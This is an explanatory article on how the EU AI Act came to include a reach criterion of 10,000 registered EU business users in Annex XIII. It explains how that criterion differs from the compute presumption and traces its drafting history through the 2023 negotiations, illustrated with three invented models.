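# How the EU AI Act came to add user reach to its frontier model thresholds

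## What the user criterion says and how it fits into the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a tool that screens CVs. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many different products. For example, ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI has run on the model gpt-4o-2024-08-06. All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and document their models, though many open-source releases are exempt from the documentation duty. Providers of a smaller group of models, those "with systemic risk", have heavier duties. The best-known test for whether a model belongs to this group is the amount of computation used to train it. A less familiar test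 is the number of businesses with access to the model. This test, in Annex XIII, point (f), uses a figure of 10,000 registered business users in the EU and was added during the negotiations of 2023.

Three institutions make EU law of this kind. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal and also enforces the rules for general-purpose models. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, each amend the proposal and have to agree on one text. Member states take turns chairing the Council for six months. The country holding this "presidency" drafts the Council's compromises and negotiates on its behalf. Spain held it in the second half of 2023. Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, small teams from both negotiate the final text with the Commission in closed meetings called "trilogues", and the full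 Parliament and the Council then vote on it. For the AI Act, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and the formal votes followed in March and May 2024.

### Two routes into the class

Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model can enter the systemic-risk class through its capabilities or through a Commission decision.

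The capability route covers any model with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That is hard to establish directly, so the legislators added a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total measures how much computing went into the model. Training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers. The total is cumulative, and the Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning among the activities that count.

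The European Commission's *Article 52* text requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Notification can be due well before training ends, because companies reserve their computing power in advance. The provider may submit arguments with the notification that, "exceptionally", this model poses no systemic risk despite its capabilities. The burden of proof is on the provider, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

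Designation works the other way round: the Commission makes the case. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. It has to find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the capability route, with regard to the criteria in Annex XIII. The words "or an impact" are easy to miss. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a RAND report, describe designation as a finding that a model has high-impact capabilities, which leaves those words out, and they are the ones through which user numbers come in. The Commission itself reads the provision more broadly. In its questions and answers the European Commission named "reach, scalability, or scaffolding" as ways in which a less advanced model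 could still be a systemic risk. ("Reach" is how widely a model is available or used; scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it do more.)

A provider can ask for a reassessment six months or more after a designation, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class.

The same duties apply whichever route brings a model into the class. The provider must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Smith and colleagues add that the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to this class, and that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained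 the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

### The seven criteria, and point (f) word by word

In a designation the Commission must take into account:

- (a) the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data;
- (c) the training compute, or a stand-in for it such as cost, time or energy;
- (d) the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences;
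- (e) benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- (f) whether the model has a high impact on the internal market because of its reach;
- (g) the number of registered end users.

Only point (f) includes a number. The figure is 10,000 "registered business users established in the Union", and the Commission is to presume the high market impact once the model "has been made available" to that many. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on the largest online platforms, contains a similar figure.

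"Made available" is a term from EU product law. The Commission's questions and answers define it as supplying a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. On that reading, a business counts once it has access, even if nobody there ever sends a prompt. The wording also sets no time period, so a customer who signed up two years ago and left would arguably still count. This differs considerably from what most people would mean by a model's users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, settles on a workable measure that counts people who send a model more than a minimum number of requests within a period such as a month.

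The word "registered" limits the count to businesses that have signed up for something, presumably an account. A firm that downloads a model's weights from a public site without registering would seem to fall outside the count, however heavily it uses them. The criterion does not specify with whom a business must be registered, which matters when one company sells access to another company's model. This omission is one of several reasons why registered business users are hard to count.

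The Act does not define "business users". In the ordinary sense, the term means companies and professionals who use the model in their work, as distinct from the end users in point (g). On that reading, a bank with 5,000 employees on one contract probably counts as one business user, as does a freelance translator with a subscription.

"Established in the Union" describes the user, not the provider. A Californian company's customers in Lyon and Gdańsk therefore count toward its model's total, but a customer in São Paulo with no European establishment does not, even if it sells to Europeans. The wording of point (g) contains no such limit, and it sets no figure or presumption.

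The rule is most open to misreading in what it presumes, because "high impact on the internal market" sounds like "high-impact capabilities". Under the capability route, reaching the compute figure creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which is enough to put it in the class. Under point (f), reaching the user figure creates a presumption only that the model has a high impact on the internal market, one of seven things the Commission has to weigh. A model that reaches the threshold of 10,000 business users therefore remains outside the class until the Commission decides to bring it in, which Article 52(4) allows but does not require.

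Recital 111 is less consistent about whether reach alone is enough. Recitals are not binding, but they help courts interpret a law. According to one sentence in this recital, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Taken alone, that would make reach sufficient. Later, however, the recital bases designation on "an overall assessment of the criteria", with the number of business and end users as one example among several. The second passage fits the binding articles much better, since Article 51 does not automatically classify a model based on its reach. Whether reach could justify a designation almost by itself is a harder question, partly because the Act's definition of systemic risk ties the risk to high-impact capabilities.

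The recital also says that, on the other route, thresholds for high-impact capabilities "could take into account" how a provider will market the model or "the number of users it may affect". So far, the only numerical threshold on that route is compute.

Röttger and colleagues offer their own explanation, not the Commission's, of why the number of users bears on risk. They argue that a chatbot with a slight political slant does little to any one person, but the same slant across millions of conversations can shift what a society believes, even if the model is not among the most capable. They concede that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they think harms of this sort are almost certainly occurring now because people already use these models very widely. The argument fits point (g) at least as well as point (f), because it concerns people who talk to a model, and a count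 of business customers captures them only indirectly.

The Commission can change any of these figures, because it has the power to amend the compute threshold and update the criteria in Annex XIII through "delegated acts", a form of secondary legislation that does not need a new trilogue. The Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, extendable by another three, and an objection from either stops the change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirmed that arrangement in July 2026 and did not amend Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII.

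### Three invented models

The difference between a presumption and a designation is easier to see with numbers. Suppose three providers offer these models in the EU:

| Model | Training compute | Users | What the law presumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 500 EU business users | High-impact capabilities |
| B | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 12,000 EU business users | High impact on the internal market |
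| C | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9,000 EU business users and 60 million registered end users | Nothing |

The compute figure for B and C comes from a common rule of thumb. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes one token, which is a word or piece of a word. Calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10% below the 10^25 threshold. If the provider used more than another 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning and synthetic data, the cumulative total would pass the threshold and the model would be in A's position.

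Although Model A has only 500 customers, its provider has to notify the Commission, and the model belongs in the class unless the provider can show that it is an exception. Having few customers would probably not be enough, because the European Commission describes the exception in terms of capability, as one for models that are not "amongst the most advanced".

Model B starts outside the class. Articles 51 and 52 don't require its provider to report reaching 10,000 business users, because the duty to notify applies only to the capability route, so the Commission would have to learn the number some other way. It could then presume that B has a high market impact and go on to the other criteria. Compute at nine-tenths of the threshold, together with strong benchmark results, would make a designation fairly easy to defend. If B handled only text and scored well behind the leading models, the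 case would be much weaker, and the Commission could reasonably decide not to designate it. B might also enter the class by the capability route, without the compute presumption, if evaluations showed that it matched the most advanced models.

Model C has the same compute and 60 million end users, but no presumption applies to it. The Commission may still designate it, as it may designate B. The end users count under point (g), and they are also evidence on whether the model has a high impact on the internal market, the question in point (f). The Commission can presume that impact for B but would have to argue for it in C's case. Another thousand business customers in the EU would trigger the presumption for C, while another 60 million end users would only strengthen the Commission's argument.

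## June to October 2023: from duties for every foundation model to a tier based on users

The user criterion grew out of a dispute over which models the AI Act should cover. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024), a legal analysis of the negotiations, describes the two starting points. In 2021, the Commission proposed regulating AI systems according to their use and asking suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with the companies building those systems. The Council's position of December 2022 extended some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems, but left the details to the Commission and let providers avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses.

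The Council settled that position within days of ChatGPT's launch. Parliament took longer, which gave it time to take the new chatbots into account, and its text went considerably further. Parliament adopted the text on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### Article 28b: every foundation model

A new Article 28b put duties on the developers of "foundation models", roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. The duties applied to the model itself, whether or not anyone had built a product on it. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, and the law firm Pinsent Masons both summarised them. A provider had to:

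- identify and reduce the risks it could foresee to people's health, safety and basic rights, as well as to the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- check that its data sources were suitable and look for bias in them;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- write documentation and instructions for companies building on the model;
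- register the model in an EU-wide database.

Developers of generative models, which produce content such as text or images, also had to disclose that the content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

None of these duties depended on a model's size or number of users. Parliament defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, as quoted in Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*. The definition gave no figure for "at scale". Recital 60g of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), draws the boundary by generality, excluding models for a narrower set of applications on the grounds that their behaviour is easier to interpret and predict. A start-up whose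 general-purpose language model had 200 customers would therefore have had the same basic duties as OpenAI with GPT-4.

Compute came up during Parliament's drafting as something to monitor. An unsigned draft from April 2023, *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), defined "large training runs" as those needing computing resources "above a very high threshold", but gave no figure. A new AI Office would issue guidelines on the threshold and keep a record of such runs. Providers would also state the computing power and training time when they registered a model. But the draft's version of Article 28b set the same duties whether or not a model's training run exceeded the threshold.

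The April draft also contained a "know your business customer" rule, which required a provider to obtain each company's name, contact details and proof of identity before letting it build on the model. If the rule had become law, every provider would have had a list from which to count at least some of its business users.

### The search for a smaller group

Developers objected to the breadth of Article 28b. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that 150 European companies signed an open letter warning of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". The French government also thought the duties too strict, and its objection became much more important in November. A Stanford University study found that developers largely fell short of Parliament's requirements, particularly on disclosing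 copyrighted data and energy use. This could be a reason to have the rules or a sign that they asked too much, and the companies preferred the second interpretation.

Dividing the models into tiers could keep strict duties for a few developers while easing them for the rest. RCG, a group working on global catastrophic risks, recommended a separate class of "frontier models", defined at first by compute, partly to relieve concerns about the duties on foundation models. Negotiators also had reason to look for a new structure because the Council's mandate was built around systems and Parliament's around models, and a compromise had to accommodate both.

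The Commission offered a compromise at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, orally and apparently without a draft. Under its "two-tier compromise solution", all foundation models would follow practices such as documentation and testing. Foundation models and general-purpose systems "with significant impact" might also face evaluations or outside audits. The Commission had not settled where to draw the line, although one source said that "size could be a criterion". That could have meant the size of the model, its training run or its user base.

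The evidence for this episode is third-hand. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), a short post by a group interested in open-source AI, quotes an AWO Agency newsletter, which quotes anonymous sources in the news outlet Contexte. But Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (2023) supports the main point. On 6 October, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that negotiators had backed extra constraints on the biggest systems and wanted to avoid overburdening start-ups. The negotiators had no written draft yet.

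### The presidency's three groups

Spain put a version in writing on 17 October. The Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) is a note from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, asking for their views before the next trilogue a week later. An annex describes possible "landing zones" for a deal, without any legal drafting. The presidency proposed three groups where the Commission had reportedly suggested two:

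| Group | What brings a model or system into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Documentation and evaluation before release; information and testing access for companies building on the model |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Training compute above a figure still to be set | The duties above, plus red-teaming by approved outsiders, risk mitigation and independent compliance checks |
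| General-purpose AI systems "used at scale" | [10 000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users | Red-teaming by approved outsiders and risk mitigation |

(Red-teaming means attacking a model or system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

The square brackets are in the original, and in a negotiating text they usually mark a number as provisional. The presidency gave no number for compute. It suggested a level matching the most powerful models expected in 2024 and 2025, and a presumption that a provider could rebut. The planned AI Office could also include a model below the threshold in exceptional cases, notably if scientists had raised concerns about it. Much of this remains in the final Act's capability route.

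The presidency justified the user thresholds in one sentence, saying that general-purpose systems with many European users "may bring about higher risks due to their wide adoption". It did not say which risks, or how they grow with the number of users. A provider above the threshold could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The presidency also considered extending the duties to systems below the threshold if they created risks that measures applied to the underlying model could not address.

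The presidency's October wording added "(i.e. developers)" after "business users", which does not appear in the final criterion. The addition makes a large difference to how many users count. With it, a bank would probably have counted only if it built something with the model, and a freelance translator with a subscription would probably not have counted.

The presidency also called counting developers "straight-forward" for systems offered through an API, a connection through which a customer's software sends requests to the provider's servers. Customers normally need an account to use an API, so the provider can count them. For systems distributed as a "library", software that developers download and run themselves, the presidency conceded that someone still had to devise a method, and left that to implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law.

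The October thresholds applied to systems, whereas the final criterion applies to models. Suppose one company trains a model and sells API access to 3,000 developers, one of whom builds a chatbot with 50 million registered users. The presidency's third group would have included the chatbot, and the chatbot's developer would have had the extra duties. The final criterion depends on how many users the model has, and the company that trained the model may not know how many people use the chatbot.

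Reach was also a minor consideration for the group defined by compute. The presidency suggested that a "very capable" model could also be identified by the amount of its training data and the number of high-risk applications built on it. The second measure was meant to capture a model's potential impact on users, and it required providers of high-risk systems to state, when registering them, which foundation model they had used. So by mid-October the drafters were already considering the reach of models as well as systems, though they applied the figure of 10,000 only to systems.

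### Where 10,000 and 45 million probably came from

Both figures were already in EU law. The Digital Services Act, which deals with online content, reserves its strictest duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. One test for gatekeeper status is whether a service has at least 45 million monthly active end users and 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU.

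The presidency did not say where it got the numbers. Kutterer finds elements of both the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act in the December agreement, and compares the provider's right to contest its classification with a similar right in the Digital Markets Act, but does not trace the figure of 10,000 to either law. The Digital Markets Act uses the same pair of numbers for the same two kinds of user, which strongly suggests that the drafters borrowed them, though this remains an inference. The presidency also borrowed openly elsewhere in the note, where it based its scheme for approved red-teamers on the "trusted flaggers" of the Digital Services Act.

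If the drafters did copy the numbers, they changed other parts of the test. The Digital Markets Act counts active users, while the presidency's note and the final AI Act count registered ones. A registration can outlast actual use, so 10,000 is easier to reach under the AI Act's wording. The Digital Markets Act also requires a company to meet both user figures, normally over three years and alongside a test of its financial size. The presidency proposed using either figure "as appropriate" and mentioned no period.

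The two laws also use the number for different purposes. Having 10,000 active business users is decent evidence that many firms depend on a platform, which regulators need to know to identify gatekeepers, but it is much weaker evidence of how much harm an AI system might do. The compute measure at least had some research on AI risk behind it. Kutterer traces it to work on AI governance, including a July 2023 paper on frontier models that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a simple threshold. Neither Kutterer nor the presidency cites any comparable work for 10,000 business users.

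### Google's objections to counting users

Google criticized the plan in an October non-paper, an unofficial position document, called *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*. Google asked negotiators to drop the "at scale" group. It also rejected compute as a measure, pointing out that two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in safety if only one developer has checked the data and tested the model.

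Google argued that user numbers are a poor guide to risk. A system with few users could have large consequences if those users make decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another for trivial tasks. People with bad intentions would look for a suitable tool even if few others used it. Google added that user numbers change over time and are not known until after release. Because other companies build the same model into many products, Google also thought it unclear how anyone could count a model's users.

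The point about timing is correct, but it only slightly weakens the presidency's plan. The presidency wanted "very capable" models red-teamed before release, and a user count could not help decide which models needed that. For systems used at scale, it called for "regular" red-teaming and set no pre-release deadline. If the concern is wide adoption, it makes sense for these duties to start once many people use a system. A changing count is a bigger problem because a system could move in and out of the group. A count of registered users would probably fluctuate less than a count of active users, but only because it includes people who have stopped using the system.

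Counting a model's users across other companies' products is the most serious practical difficulty of the four. The presidency had avoided much of it by counting the users of systems, which the provider of an API can see. The drafters lost that advantage when they moved the threshold to models.

The deeper disagreement is over whether user numbers indicate anything about risk. Google accepted that the probability of harm from known risks "might increase with the scale of deployment", but held that harmful capabilities drive risk and "not scale alone". An independent study for the Commission on the Digital Services Act, which Kutterer describes, suggests how harmfulness and scale can be assessed together. It examined when content from Russian disinformation campaigns on online platforms becomes a systemic risk. The study combined a judgement of how dangerous the content was in its context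 with a measure of how many people saw it, or how intensively. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience needed for a systemic risk.

As an illustration, each kind of content could be given a severity score, and the risk could be called systemic when that score multiplied by the number of people exposed reaches one million. Content with a score of 100 would then reach the threshold with an audience of 10,000, while content with a score of 1 would need a million people.

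Google's examples fit this pattern quite well. The system used by a few decision-makers in a critical sector combines high severity with a small audience, and the trivial tasks combine very low severity with a large one. The examples show that a user count cannot measure risk by itself, but for harms of moderate severity, the size of the audience may still determine whether the risk is systemic.

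But the same reasoning makes a fixed threshold hard to defend. If the audience needed depends on the severity of the harm, 10,000 users will be too many for some systems and too few for others. That is a reason to treat the number of users as one factor among several, as the final Annex XIII does, rather than let it trigger duties automatically. The presidency's exemption and its possible extension below the threshold would have reduced the problem but not removed it.

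Kutterer cautions that the study's method cannot be applied directly to AI models, because the public cannot directly access a model's output the way it can a post on a platform. A count of 10,000 business users also doesn't show the size of a model's audience, since each could be a developer with no customers or a company serving millions. The study came out in August 2023, before the presidency's note, but the presidency did not cite it. The study is a good answer to Google, but it is not evidence of what the drafters had in mind.

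Google preferred to test what a model can do, and compared performance benchmarks to crash tests for cars. But it acknowledged that such benchmarks were not yet established and that capabilities "remain different from risk", since a weaker model can be more dangerous if someone deploys it in a high-risk area. Its preferred measure therefore had part of the weakness it criticised in user counts.

### European developers and the October trilogue

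Smaller European companies focused their objections on the compute threshold. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the AI companies Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, appeared on 24 October, the day of the trilogue. The signatories did not oppose tiers as such, but argued that the number of operations has no bearing on a model's risk, that the threshold would need constant updating and that developers could easily get round it. They also denied any correlation between compute and capabilities, which is too strong a claim. Even Google accepted that the two are correlated when the model's architecture, training algorithm and data stay the same. The statement also defines FLOPS as operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed, whereas the proposed threshold was based on the total number of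 operations used in training.

The signatories described the user thresholds accurately, but their only objection was a general one, that fixed metrics would be neither practicable nor flexible. They proposed sorting models by openness instead. A developer that published its model, along with documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use, would have no further obligations. Developers of closed models would face outside red-teaming and independent audits. A very widely used model could therefore have avoided the heavier duties if its developer published it with the required documents.

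Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported that after the session the negotiators still had to define the criteria for a "high impact" foundation model, and that Parliament's representatives opposed a fee to help finance the AI Office. The negotiators postponed the unresolved issues to the next trilogue, on 6 December.

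## November 2023: the French, German and Italian objection and the redrafting

After the October trilogue, the negotiators seemed to agree that providers of the most powerful foundation models should have extra duties, but had no rule for identifying those models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a draft that the Spanish presidency presented on 5 November. The draft would have required every provider of a foundation model to document its model's performance and limits and show that it complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and meet auditing obligations.

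### Who should set the criteria

The Council wanted the Commission to define "most powerful" through secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act coming into force. Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself because it considered the choice too important to leave to the Commission. The Council's plan allowed more time to study the models, but a company might have waited a year and a half to learn whether the heavier duties applied to it.

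DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), another law firm's summary, lists the criteria that leading MEPs had ready, which included the size of the training data, the number of parameters, computing resources and benchmark performance. The Commission would have worked out how to measure these and adjusted the thresholds as the technology changed. Both sides therefore gave the Commission a role but disagreed about how much to fix in advance. The choice of threshold mattered a great deal, as Kutterer reports that the compute thresholds under discussion ran from 10^21 to 10^26 operations, a 100,000-fold difference.

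None of the four criteria that DLA Piper names concerns users. Taylor Wessing's account of the November draft also does not mention the October category for general-purpose AI systems "used at scale". According to that account, a provider that licensed a general-purpose system to a company that used it for a high-risk purpose had to specify the possible high-risk uses and give the company the information it needed to comply. The drafters seem to have removed user numbers from the text by early November, although a law firm's summary is weak evidence that the text omitted them.

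### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

The talks broke down at the end of that week, but accounts differ on the day. Taylor Wessing gives Thursday 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group that Parliament's representatives reportedly ended two hours early. DLA Piper gives 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was there and told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that Parliament "left the room" on Friday the 10th. Parliament has no seat in the Council's working groups, so Taylor Wessing has probably merged two meetings, one on the 9th where governments attacked the plan and one on the 10th where Parliament's team walked out. Digital Watch, a digital policy news service, says the walkout signalled that Parliament would not accept a law that left out foundation models. Zenner put the Act's chances at 10% at best that Friday,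 and at about even by the following Wednesday.

France and Germany led the objection, and Italy joined them. Taylor Wessing attributes their position to pressure from national AI companies, above all France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha, which feared falling further behind American and Chinese competitors.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha both had access to their governments. Cédric O, President Macron's former secretary of state for the digital economy, part-owned and advised Mistral, according to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. O had helped organise the open letter against Parliament's text in June, and warned in October that the Act could "kill" Mistral. Aleph Alpha's chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, argued against any regulation of "foundational technology" on a panel with Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, who cited the company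 as one that might struggle to comply.

This shows that the companies and the governments wanted the same thing and talked, but not that the companies changed anyone's mind. Both governments were already spending heavily on AI and had said publicly that they feared overregulation. The reversal was also less sudden than it looked in Brussels. Ministers from the three countries had met in Rome in late October and promised in their press release to reduce "unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies". The same phrase, with the same capital letter, appears in the paper they circulated three weeks later.

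### The three governments' non-paper

That paper was *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), by Italy, France and Germany. The three governments circulated it on 18 November, according to *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, a report by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe.

The paper's main argument is that the risks of AI lie in how people apply it, not in the technology itself. On this view, if one company uses a model to write advertising slogans and another uses the same model to screen job applicants, the law should regulate the second use, not the model. The governments therefore preferred rules for general-purpose AI systems. For foundation models they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", drawing on principles agreed by the G7.

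Developers would have to publish a "model card" describing each model. Following industry practice, the card might give the number of parameters, the intended use and limitations, the results of studies on bias, and any red-teaming for security. A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report a developer that broke the code. There would be no sanctions at first. The EU could design a sanctions system, after an impact assessment, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and did not correct the problem.

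The non-paper addresses tiers in a single sentence: "We are however opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models." It gives no reason and does not mention user numbers, reach or training compute. The three governments were rejecting tiers of any kind. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* reports one possible reason: customers might trust the smaller European providers less if the rules bound only the large, mostly American ones. That concern would apply to a tier defined by any measure.

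The governments' principle fits a user threshold slightly better than a compute threshold, because the number of businesses with access to a model depends on what happened after release, while training compute depends on how the company built it. The fit is loose, since 10,000 firms might all use a model for routine translation. But the three governments said they preferred to regulate systems, which the October group for systems used at scale had covered, and their sentence on tiers did not apply to that group.

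### Replies to the non-paper

A Parliament official called the non-paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Voss said Parliament could not accept it. A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs leading the negotiations, had suggested that leaving the details to a future AI body and implementing acts might end the deadlock, but said Parliament did not want this outcome.

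AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that dropping foundation models would make the Act "a historic failure", as Bareis recounts in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*. Unlike the start-ups, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized firms, wanted requirements on the models, according to Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies foundation models. Many of those firms build on other companies' models, so rules that covered only applications would leave them with most of the compliance work.

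The critics' best argument was that companies further down the chain can't solve some problems themselves. TIME cites a report in which the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, pointed out that a developer may violate people's privacy when it collects training data, and that a company that later builds an application on the model can't undo the violation. The Stanford researchers added that model providers often have the bargaining power to dictate contract terms, so their customers may be unable to get the information they need. Model cards would have helped provide that information if developers had published good ones.

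### The Commission's text of 19 November

The day after the non-paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that kept two tiers but weakened them. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", a term that applied "regardless of the way the model is released on the market", and defined general-purpose AI systems separately. The non-paper had asked for such a distinction. The Commission also took up model cards and added codes of practice to help providers comply.

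A smaller group of models with systemic risk would have had further obligations. Taylor Wessing describes these as additional monitoring, while TIME, which had seen the text, describes only a non-binding code of conduct. Taylor Wessing says systemic risk would "initially" be measured by computing power, which left room for other measures later. Neither TIME nor either law firm mentions a user threshold in this text, so as far as these accounts show, a model's reach had no part in the classification on 19 November.

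MEPs discussed the text with Council and Commission officials on 21 November, and two people present told TIME that further talks would probably centre on it. In a working document of 24 November, which DLA Piper summarises, MEPs accepted codes of practice on condition that they complemented binding transparency rules for all foundation models and that smaller firms, civil society and academics drafted them. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on foundation models, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

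### Stanford's proposal to measure impact

On 1 December, the Stanford researchers published a proposal that they hoped all sides could accept. Disclosure duties would apply to every foundation model, and models with "demonstrated" impact on society would also be subject to red-teaming, outside audits and requirements to report harmful incidents. The Act would base the threshold on impact, and the AI Office would choose the figure and could change it quickly. Other measures would serve as a fallback if nobody could measure impact well enough by 2025 or 2026.

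They listed seven possible measures and considered how anyone would find out the numbers:

| Measure | Source of the number |
|---|---|
| Customers or other entities paying for the model | The provider's own records |
| Applications built on the model | Providers and distributors sharing data, or market surveillance |
| High-risk systems built on the model | EU registrations that name the underlying model |
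| Users of all systems built on the model | Providers and distributors sharing data, or market surveillance |
| Users of the high-risk systems | EU registrations that name the underlying model |
| High-risk areas, such as employment, that those systems cover | EU registrations that name the underlying model |
| Queries sent to the model | Providers and distributors sharing data, or market surveillance |

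They thought the first was the only count that every provider should know directly. That is probably right for a company selling access through its own website, but resold access and free downloads would distort this count much as they would distort a count of registered business users. The registration method also has a gap, because the EU could count the users of high-risk systems only if each registration included a user figure as well as the name of the model.

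The researchers compared their registration idea to citations. Scientists can't see who reads their papers, but anyone can count how often those papers are cited. If developers had to declare which models they used, regulators could count a model's dependents in the same way, even for an open model.

Counting paying customers is fairly close to counting registered business users, though the two counts would differ for a model with many free accounts. The Stanford researchers declined to suggest a figure, because companies disclosed too little about their models' impact to justify one. The proposal can't be the source of the Act's user criterion, because three days earlier the presidency had sent the member states a text that included a figure.

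### Reach as an automatic trigger

That text is an annex to document 16097/23, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency sent it to the member states' ambassadors on 28 November, seeking a mandate for the December trilogue. According to the covering note, the compromise "initially classifies" models with systemic risk using "two quantitative thresholds", training compute "as well as" the number of business users. On its own, this wording could mean a model has to pass both thresholds.

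The annex shows that either high-impact capabilities or reach was enough to put a model in the class. Its Article A lists three grounds: high-impact capabilities, a significant impact on the internal market due to reach, and a decision by the AI Office. A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was presumed to meet the first, and a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union was presumed to meet the second. The three grounds are not joined by "or", but Article B requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets "points (a) or (b)". If a model had to meet all three, every model in the class would need an AI Office decision, and the presumptions would have little purpose.

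A provider whose model reached 10,000 business users would therefore have had to notify the Commission within two weeks, and could have argued for an exception, as providers can under the final Act when a model reaches the compute threshold. Without an exception, the model would have been in the class, and its provider would have had most of the duties that the final Act imposes, plus a duty to help the Commission prepare codes of practice. This made reach an automatic trigger. It also meant that the Commission would have learned user numbers from providers, whereas the final Act leaves open how the Commission would get them.

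The three invented models used earlier to explain the final Act show how much this differs from it:

| Model | Compute and users | Thresholds of 28 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^25 FLOP; 500 EU business users | Below both | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| B | 9 × 10^24 FLOP; 12,000 EU business users | In the class through reach | Outside unless the Commission acts |
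| C | 9 × 10^24 FLOP; 9,000 EU business users and 60 million end users | Below both | Outside unless the Commission acts |

With the compute threshold at 10^26, the top of the range Kutterer reports, many of the models covered would have qualified through the user threshold. That threshold could also have covered a European start-up whose modest model had attracted many users, which seems at odds with the concerns France and Germany had raised all month.

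In this draft, the Commission could designate other models based on their parameters or training data, training cost and benchmark results. These criteria resembled those MEPs had proposed and did not include user numbers. In the final Act, user numbers are one of the designation criteria and are no longer an automatic trigger.

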